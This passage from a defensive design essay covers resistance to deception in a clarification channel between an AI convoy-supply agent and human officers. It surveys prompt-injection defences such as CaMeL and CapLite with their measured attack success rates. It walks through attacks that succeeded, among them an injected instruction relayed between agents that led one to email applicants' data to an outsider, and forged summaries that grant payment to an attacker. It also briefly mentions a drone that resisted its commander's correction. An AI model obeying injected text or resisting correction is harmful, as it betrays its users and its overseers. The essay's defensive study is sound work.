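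A speech recogniser could also erase a duress signal by correcting an officer's deliberate mispronunciation. A language model that tidies up an answer could remove an odd phrase used as a signal, and a form with boxes only for "north" and "south" has no place for one. Ordinary software should therefore check for the signal before anything else processes the answer. It should also keep the signal from the language model, because an attacker might trick the model into revealing it.

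Even a well-designed duress code only delays a captor. Ubbink gave up his security check after five days in prison, because the Germans seemed to know everything already and he wanted to stay alive. Keys that expire within hours limit what a captor can gain by waiting. But an officer who believes a forged report has no reason to use a duress code at all.

### When a free officer is misled

In the convoy example, a forged report that friendly troops hold the south crossing makes the agent ask which crossing the commander meant. The logistics officer remembers that the commander meant north, and the report can't change that memory. So the enemy forges a second report that artillery can now reach the north bridge. Both reports appear in the agent's question and on the officer's own screen. The officer, who has authority to change the route, answers "south".

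The answer passes every check because the officer is free, has the right key and is replying to the right question. The agent then sends the trucks to an undefended riverbank, at a loss of 100. The code can verify that the officer made the decision, but not whether the officer's beliefs about the river are true.

Sahoo describes the same weakness in agents, which can misread an authentic command because of planted intelligence. When the officer and the agent read the same reports, one forged report can prompt the agent to ask for clarification and then mislead the officer into giving the wrong answer.

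A headquarters might respond by requiring a second officer to approve the change. Suppose the reports are forged, and a single officer has an 80 per cent chance of believing them. If the first officer believes them, the second will probably believe them too, perhaps 95 times in 100, because both read the same convincing text. The chance that both believe the reports is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, so adding the second officer reduces the chance of deception by only four percentage points.

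Suppose the first officer instead radios an engineer who can see the north bridge. To keep up the deception, the enemy would also have to mislead the engineer or forge the engineer's reply. If the enemy manages this one time in ten, its overall chance of success falls to 8 per cent.

| Who checks the forged reports | Chance that the deception succeeds | Expected loss from the wrong crossing |
|---|---|---|
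| One officer | 80 per cent | 80 |
| Two officers who read the same reports | 76 per cent | 76 |
| One officer and an engineer at the bridge | 8 per cent | 8 |

The engineer is worth calling even when forgeries are fairly rare. If the call adds a delay of 5, it is worthwhile when more than about 7 per cent of such reports are forged. Asking a second officer adds a delay of only 1, but is worthwhile only when more than 25 per cent are forged. A second officer can still catch a careless mistake, such as pressing the wrong button, because two people are less likely to make the same slip.

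### How one source can look like many

An agent can become falsely confident if it counts copies of a report as separate evidence. The first forged report lowered the agent's probability for north from 0.95 to 0.85. If three intelligence summaries then repeat that report and the agent treats each as new evidence, the probability falls to about 0.13, so the agent now rates south as much more likely. In Sahoo's invented drone scenario, the drone that most resisted the commander's correction had gathered extra "corroborating" evidence, all of it from the falsified source.

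The Germans manufactured this kind of agreement for SOE. In August 1942, after London had ordered an attack on a radio station at Kootwijk, they staged one with blank ammunition and reported that it had failed. Newspapers in the occupied Netherlands carried the story the next day. Blizard replied that the supposed leader of the attack, who was a prisoner, had won a British decoration. A year later, the Germans sent London a courier who believed he was working for the resistance. He carried reports written by Giskes and a colleague, and Blizard's successor took his arrival as a sign that all was well.

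The radio messages, the newspapers and the courier all agreed, but the Germans could influence all three. Better evidence came from events that were harder for them to disguise. The Royal Air Force was losing more than 10 per cent of its aircraft on these flights over the Netherlands, when 1 to 3 per cent was normal for such missions. London repeatedly asked for agents to come home and report, and each time the Germans invented an excuse, such as the agent's death in a gunfight.

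For the convoy, a scout and a drone aren't independent sources if both report through the same captured radio. A second language model isn't independent of the first if it reads the same intelligence summary. When headquarters counts sources, it should ask what the enemy would have to capture or deceive to make each one wrong.

### Whether human judgement catches the deception

Supporters of human control can reply that an experienced officer will sense when something doesn't fit, as some people did during the Englandspiel. In May 1943, Colonel de Bruijne, who supplied SOE with Dutch recruits, refused to provide any more, partly because none of the agents had come back. But one person's suspicion wasn't enough, and SOE's Dutch section still trusted its network that September.

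In experiments from 2026 by Moosmann and colleagues, many security analysts overlooked evidence that was available to them. Similarly, an officer with a radio link to the bridge might not think to use it.

Most of the people in Anthropic's test of a coding agent let a plainly dangerous command through, and a well-written false report is harder to spot because nothing about it looks dangerous. An officer who knows the ground, though, may notice details that an outsider would miss. Neither experiment gave people a false report planted by an adversary, so neither shows how often an officer would believe one. The 80 per cent in the convoy calculation is only an assumption.

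An officer's judgement is most useful when it draws on information the enemy hasn't tampered with. An officer who spoke to the engineers at the north bridge an hour ago can doubt the artillery report for a specific reason. Even an experienced officer has much less to add after spending the day reading the same information as the agent.

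## How to design a clarification channel that resists deception

The design of the clarification channel starts before the convoy leaves the depot, because an agent that already knows which crossing the commander means does not need to ask.

### Settling ambiguities in advance

At the depot, the staff can run the agent on the real order, feed it plausible false reports, and note every question it asks. The commander then answers those questions in a signed list of advance instructions. For the convoy, the commander might instruct the agent to use the north crossing and never to use the south crossing without a signed answer. If anyone reports the north bridge closed, the agent would drive to the staging point and ask what to do.

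Such a list makes it much harder for the enemy to create doubt. Suppose it raises the agent's starting probability for north from 0.95 to 0.995. To make the agent ask, the enemy then needs a false report with a strength of about 22, up from just over 2. The forged report that lowered p from 0.95 to 0.85 would now lower it only to 0.98, so the trucks would keep driving.

Experiments with civilian agents also suggest that precise orders are safer. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted users' requests by how much of the task they left to documents that an attacker could write. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, a standard prompt injection succeeded in 43 per cent of cases when the user had named the action and all its details. It succeeded in 64 per cent when a document supplied some of the details, and in 88 per cent when the document also determined the action. The last figure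 comes from only 24 cases, and the attacks used hidden instructions, not conflicting facts.

The timing of a clarification also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave civilian agents incomplete tasks and supplied the missing fact at a fixed point in the work. In one group of tasks, the missing fact was the goal, and the study counted a success if at least one of three attempts worked. Agents that learned the goal after 10 per cent of the work succeeded 78 per cent of the time, nearly as often as agents with complete instructions. After 30 per cent of the work, the rate was 50 per cent, and after 70 per cent the information no longer helped. Supplying missing inputs, such as which data source to use, helped until about halfway through the work. The samples were small, but the results support settling the purpose of a mission before departure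 and leaving for later only questions such as which road is open.

Designers shouldn't rely on the agent to decide when to ask for clarification. When Gulati and colleagues left that decision to three models, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

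Advance instructions can go out of date, and the enemy may get the whole list by capturing a truck. An enemy who learns one of the conditions can also try to trigger it. An unsigned report should therefore trigger only a step the convoy can reverse, such as driving to the staging point.

### What the officer sees

The officer's screen should show each remaining question as a short list of numbered options, with the source of every conflicting fact.

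| Option | Supporting fact | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. North crossing | The engineers have finished the bridge | Signed report from the engineers, 12:40 |
| 2. South crossing | Friendly troops hold the crossing | One unsigned scout report by radio, 13:52, which three summaries repeat |
| 3. Neither | | |
| 4. Wait | | |

With this list, the officer can see that all the evidence for the south crossing comes from one unsigned message. Ordinary software should fill in the source column from its records, because a language model that has read the forged report might describe it as reliable. The crossings should come from the signed operation plan, so that an enemy can't add an option through a false report. The screen should also leave out the agent's preferred interpretation, because officers might learn to approve it by habit.

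Civil air traffic control already uses fixed replies in controller-pilot data link communications (CPDLC), a system that lets controllers and pilots exchange text. A working paper published by ICAO (2019), the UN's aviation agency, says pilots have a standard set of responses and advises both sides to avoid free text because it can cause misinterpretation. The valid replies in *ENR 7.2 Data Link Procedures*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, include WILCO ("will comply"), UNABLE and STANDBY, so a pilot can refuse or ask for time. The FAA's *Section 2. En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* also forbids controllers from using free text for control instructions that need an acknowledgement. These rules address misunderstanding, but a fixed list also gives an attacker fewer ways to deceive.

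### Passing on only the chosen option

When the reply arrives, software checks the sender, the question it answers and the expiry time. It then looks up the chosen number, enters "north" in the route planner, and discards everything else in the message. A choice among four options carries two bits of information, which is too little to contain an instruction.

If the agent accepts only the number of a listed option as a reply, an enemy can't attach extra instructions to a true answer, as Sehwag and colleagues did. Their two defences only partly blocked that attack. An enemy who can forge a valid "2" can still deceive the agent, so the channel also needs authentication.

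The principle behind this step is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. This principle comes from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (June 2025), by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues at institutions including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose six ways to restrict what an agent can do. The table applies each to the convoy.

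| Pattern | How it could work for the convoy | What an enemy could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns an order into one of a few fixed commands and never sees the results | Very little through reports, but the agent can't react to what it finds |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any reports | Change the details of a planned action, such as the text of a message |
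| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each report and returns only "yes" or "no" | Make a report produce a false "yes" |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing the reports, and another reads them but has no tools | Change the facts that the reading model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the reports | Change the values that the program handles |
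| Context minimisation | Software deletes the wording of a request after turning it into a fixed query | Influence the query itself |

The numbered answer is a strict form of the action-selector pattern, because ordinary software makes the selection and no model has to read the reply. But the agent still has to read scouts' reports, which requires one of the more flexible patterns.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

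CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL combines two language models with an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs programs. CaMeL could work for the convoy as follows.

1. A planning model reads the signed order, but no reports, and writes a short program. The program might check the road, ask the officer to choose a crossing, and release the trucks.

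2. The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.

3. When the program needs a fact from a report, a quarantined model with no tools extracts it. The interpreter stores the fact with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.

4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. The policy for releasing trucks might accept a crossing only from the commander's order or a verified answer.

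An instruction hidden in a scout's report to go south can change what the quarantined model extracts from the report, but it can't add an action to the program. The policy also doesn't allow releasing the trucks based on a scout's report.

Two studies from late 2026 measured the protection and its drawbacks on civilian office tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL on 15 freely downloadable models, most of them small. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) used five commercial models and divided each job among several cooperating agents. The table gives the results as percentages.

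| Models | Attacks that succeeded, without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, with CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, without CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed, with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 open models (Xu and colleagues) | 16.7 | 0.1 | 59.4 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 36.1 | 0.5 | 78.4 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 24.6 | 0.4 | 76.3 | 42.3 |
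| Claude Fable 5 (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 1.5 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 |

The protection also held when attackers adapted. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite each attack several times in response to its results, and attacks on CaMeL succeeded at most 1.8 per cent of the time on any of five models. But on four of those models, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks more than any of the other nine defences they compared.

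Most of the loss comes from writing the program before seeing the data. Small models often wrote programs that didn't run, in 68 per cent of cases for one model. Stronger models wrote working programs but couldn't add a step when a report showed that one was needed. Agents also sometimes received data for a slightly different period or machine than they had asked about, and the program continued anyway. A supply agent could similarly act on yesterday's report on the bridge when it had asked for today's.

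CaMeL reduces completion rates more on some tasks than on others. On industrial maintenance jobs, it cut GPT-5.5's rate from 87.5 to 82.1 per cent and Claude Fable 5's from 88.4 to 67.0 per cent. A supply agent has few tools and a predictable job, so it might lose less than an office assistant, but nobody has published a test of one. Its designers can limit the loss by ending every program with the same instruction: if nothing else applies, drive to the staging point and ask.

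### What an enemy can still influence

False data can't add a step to a CaMeL program, but it can affect which of the planned steps the program takes. If the program sends the convoy south whenever a scout reports the north bridge closed, a forged report can trigger that move. The security policy should therefore cover the conditions in the program as well as the values it passes to tools. Under such a policy, the program could send the convoy to the staging point on a scout's report, but would need a verified answer to change the crossing.

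CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give one another work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL. The first read a database of job applicants, the second summarised the results, and the third sent the summary to a colleague. An attacker's instruction in the database had no effect on the first two agents, but the second included it in its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

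The remedy was to send instructions and data between agents separately and have software block any instruction that depended on a tool's output. After these changes, no attack in the test succeeded. In a brigade, a route-planning agent should send the crossing to the supply agent as a labelled value with its source attached, never inside a sentence that the supply agent will read as an order.

Xu and colleagues designed a simpler system, CapLite, for small models of the kind that might run on a truck. The model proposes a list of actions before it reads any data, rather than writing a program or a security policy. It then fills each gap in the list by choosing a value that software has extracted, or by answering "none" or "ask". Software allows an action only if the user's request, or a later confirmation, contains every value that determines whom or what the action affects. None of 13,935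 attacks succeeded, and the models completed 28.1 per cent of harmless tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL.

CapLite also asks the user to confirm a recipient's name when it appears only in a document. The test left these requests unanswered, and they caused 8 to 12 per cent of the failures. In a headquarters, each request would join the officer's queue, so a designer who tightens the agent's security has to check that the officer can handle the extra work.

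### When software condenses the agent's memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the surrounding software replaces earlier messages with a summary written by a model. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects an agent's permissions. They recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and the software inserted every one as if it were a message from the user.

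This undermines any safeguard that uses the user's latest message to work out what the agent may do. In one test, the user of a simulated banking agent gave a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker's notice stated a different account number as fact and contained no instruction. After software summarised the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91 per cent of cases, or 59 per cent when a stronger model derived them, while permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed one.

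The models that wrote the summaries usually flagged hidden instructions but seldom flagged false claims. Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries cannot solve this problem, because a system that has only the text must treat a forged record the same as a genuine one if the two look identical.

Their solution is to give the agent and the safeguard different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, but software attaches an authentication code to each of the user's messages when it arrives and copies the message unchanged each time the history is condensed. Before deriving permissions, the software checks that the list of messages is genuine, complete and in the right order. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. Checking for completeness matters because an attacker might remove a later message that cancelled an earlier one.

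In 40 attacked runs, seven attacks succeeded without the fix and none with it, as long as the agent worked from the summary. The checks took less than half a millisecond. Condensing the conversation still reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, from 27 of 40 with the full conversation to 19 when software presented the summary as tool output. The fix also can't make a vague request precise, so when the user didn't name a recipient, the permissions sometimes still allowed a payment to the attacker.

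CaMeL was more resistant because it attaches authority to individual values, but 3 of 36 attacks still succeeded after condensing. OpenAI changed Codex's safety reviewer in October 2026 so that it no longer treats a summary as the user's words.

A two-day convoy journey could easily generate more information than the agent can keep in memory, and the agent's summary might record a scout's claim about the south crossing as the commander's decision. The signed order, the advance instructions and every verified answer should therefore stay in a separate store that the agent can't alter. The software that releases the trucks should use that store instead of the summary.

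### When the right answer isn't on the list

A fixed list of options may not include the right answer. The officer may know that both bridges are under fire, or that engineers have opened a ferry the agent has no record of. Suppose the right answer is missing from one list in twenty. If the officer has to pick one of the wrong crossings, the loss in those cases is 100, or an average of 5 per question. If the officer can press "Neither" and start a 30-minute procedure, the loss in those cases is 25, or an average of 1.25 per question.

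The slower procedure could work like this.

1. When "Neither" arrives, the agent takes a reversible step, such as driving to the staging point.

2. The officer writes the answer in ordinary language and signs it.

3. A quarantined model, with no tools, turns the text into fields that the route planner accepts: a crossing, a time and any condition.

4. Software checks that the officer has authority over each field and that the places exist on the map.

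5. The officer reads the completed fields and signs them. If the decision could cost lives, a second person who has other sources of information also signs.

6. The agent receives only the signed fields.

The officer approves the exact order the trucks will follow, so an instruction hidden in the text can do harm only if the officer overlooks it in the completed fields. If the answer includes a condition that the form has no field for, the officer will see that it is missing, and a person then has to speak to the convoy directly.

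An enemy can try to provoke these slow answers. If one question in twenty needs one, and it takes the officer nine minutes instead of three, the mean time to an answer at 15 questions an hour rises from 12 minutes to about 20. The free-text procedure therefore needs its own quota. The procedure also brings back the risk that officers approve actions because they are tired, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues identify as a weakness of any defence that relies on human confirmation.

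### When a second channel helps

The FAA's *Chapter 14. Data Link Communications* requires a backup voice channel whenever controllers and pilots exchange text messages over CPDLC. If the data link fails, controllers must settle every open message with each aircraft by voice. A convoy needs the same rule for any question still open when it loses its main link.

A second channel adds little if the enemy can attack both at once. Suppose the enemy jams the main radio 20 per cent of the time. If jamming affects an independent second link equally often, both fail 4 per cent of the time. But if the second link uses a nearby frequency and fails in three out of four cases when the first does, both fail 15 per cent of the time. Similarly, if a satellite terminal shares the radio's generator, losing the generator can disable both.

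The two channels also need separate people and separate data. If both links go to the same officer, the second doesn't shorten the queue. The person on the second channel should have direct knowledge of what the agent is asking about, like the engineer at the bridge.

Designers also have to decide what happens when only one answer arrives, or when two answers disagree. Suppose the enemy can jam each link 20 per cent of the time and forge an answer on each link 5 per cent of the time, independently.

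| Rule | No usable answer because of jamming | Enemy can forge enough answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an answer from either link | 4 per cent | 9.75 per cent |
| Require matching answers from both links | 36 per cent | 0.25 per cent |

Requiring an answer over both links makes forgery very difficult, but it lets the enemy stop the convoy by attacking the weaker link. A commander might accept that risk for the brigade's last ammunition but not for spare tyres. Signed answers are much harder to forge, so for most questions the agent can safely accept one from either link. If two valid answers conflict, the agent should drive to the staging point.

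### How to test the channel

An opposing team that knows the design and has time to adapt should attack the channel before an enemy does. Fixed tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, a filter called PIGuard blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent succeeded after six rounds of rewriting, even though the attacker saw only whether each attempt had worked.

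Five measurements cover the main risks.

- **Questions provoked per hour.** The convoy's officer has no spare capacity left once the team provokes five an hour. Testers should also count the necessary questions that the agent fails to ask, or an agent that never asks will get a perfect score.

- **Share of forged answers acted on.** The team should try wrong options, replayed answers, added text and cancelled keys, and testers should report each separately. If 60 independent attempts at one kind of forgery all fail, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true success rate is below 5 per cent, the convoy's limit when p is 0.85. Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300.

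- **Wait for urgent questions during a flood.** Real officers should answer, including some near the end of a long shift. Testers should record the slowest one in twenty waits as well as the mean, and include questions with known answers to see whether accuracy falls.

- **Share of genuine answers rejected.** The test should include radio noise, inaccurate clocks and expired permissions. If each rejection sends the convoy to the staging point at a loss of 8, rejecting one answer in twenty causes an average loss of 0.4.

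- **Loss under jamming.** The team should start jamming just after the agent asks, for periods of different lengths, and repeat the test with forged reports. Testers can then compare the losses with what the fallback should allow.

### The convoy before and after

The final table shows each attack on the convoy separately. In the "before" column, the agent has no advance instructions, its question waits in a single queue, and it accepts any reply in the officer's name. If no reply comes, it halts where it is. In the "after" column, it has advance instructions, priority for urgent questions, authenticated answers with fixed options, a second link and a staging point.

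All the losses are calculated from assumptions. Every row assumes a loss of 10 for each 12 minutes of delay and 100 for the wrong crossing. The officer receives 15 genuine questions an hour and takes three minutes to answer each.

Some of the gains are fragile. Unless the advance instructions raise the agent's starting probability to at least about 0.97, the forged report still makes it ask, and the loss stays at 10. Priority shortens the convoy's wait during a flood only by lengthening the wait for routine questions. If the enemy can shell the staging point, the loss under jamming could be higher than before.

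| Attack | Calculated loss before | Calculated loss after | Assumed for this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ambiguity | 10, because the agent stops to ask | 1.7, the remaining risk of misreading the order as the agent drives on | The report lowers p from 0.95 to 0.85; advance instructions raise the starting p to 0.995 |
| Flooding | 50, for an answer after 60 minutes | 5.3, for an answer after 6.4 minutes | The enemy provokes four extra questions an hour and can't make them urgent; the convoy's question is one of three urgent ones an hour |
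| Jamming | 20, for missing a slot at the bridge | 8, for moving to the staging point | p is 0.85; the jamming lasts for one slot; the staging point is safe |
| Forgery | 110, for the delay and the wrong crossing | 21, mostly for asking twice | The enemy blocks the real answer; every forgery works before the changes and one in 100 after; asking again takes another 12 minutes |
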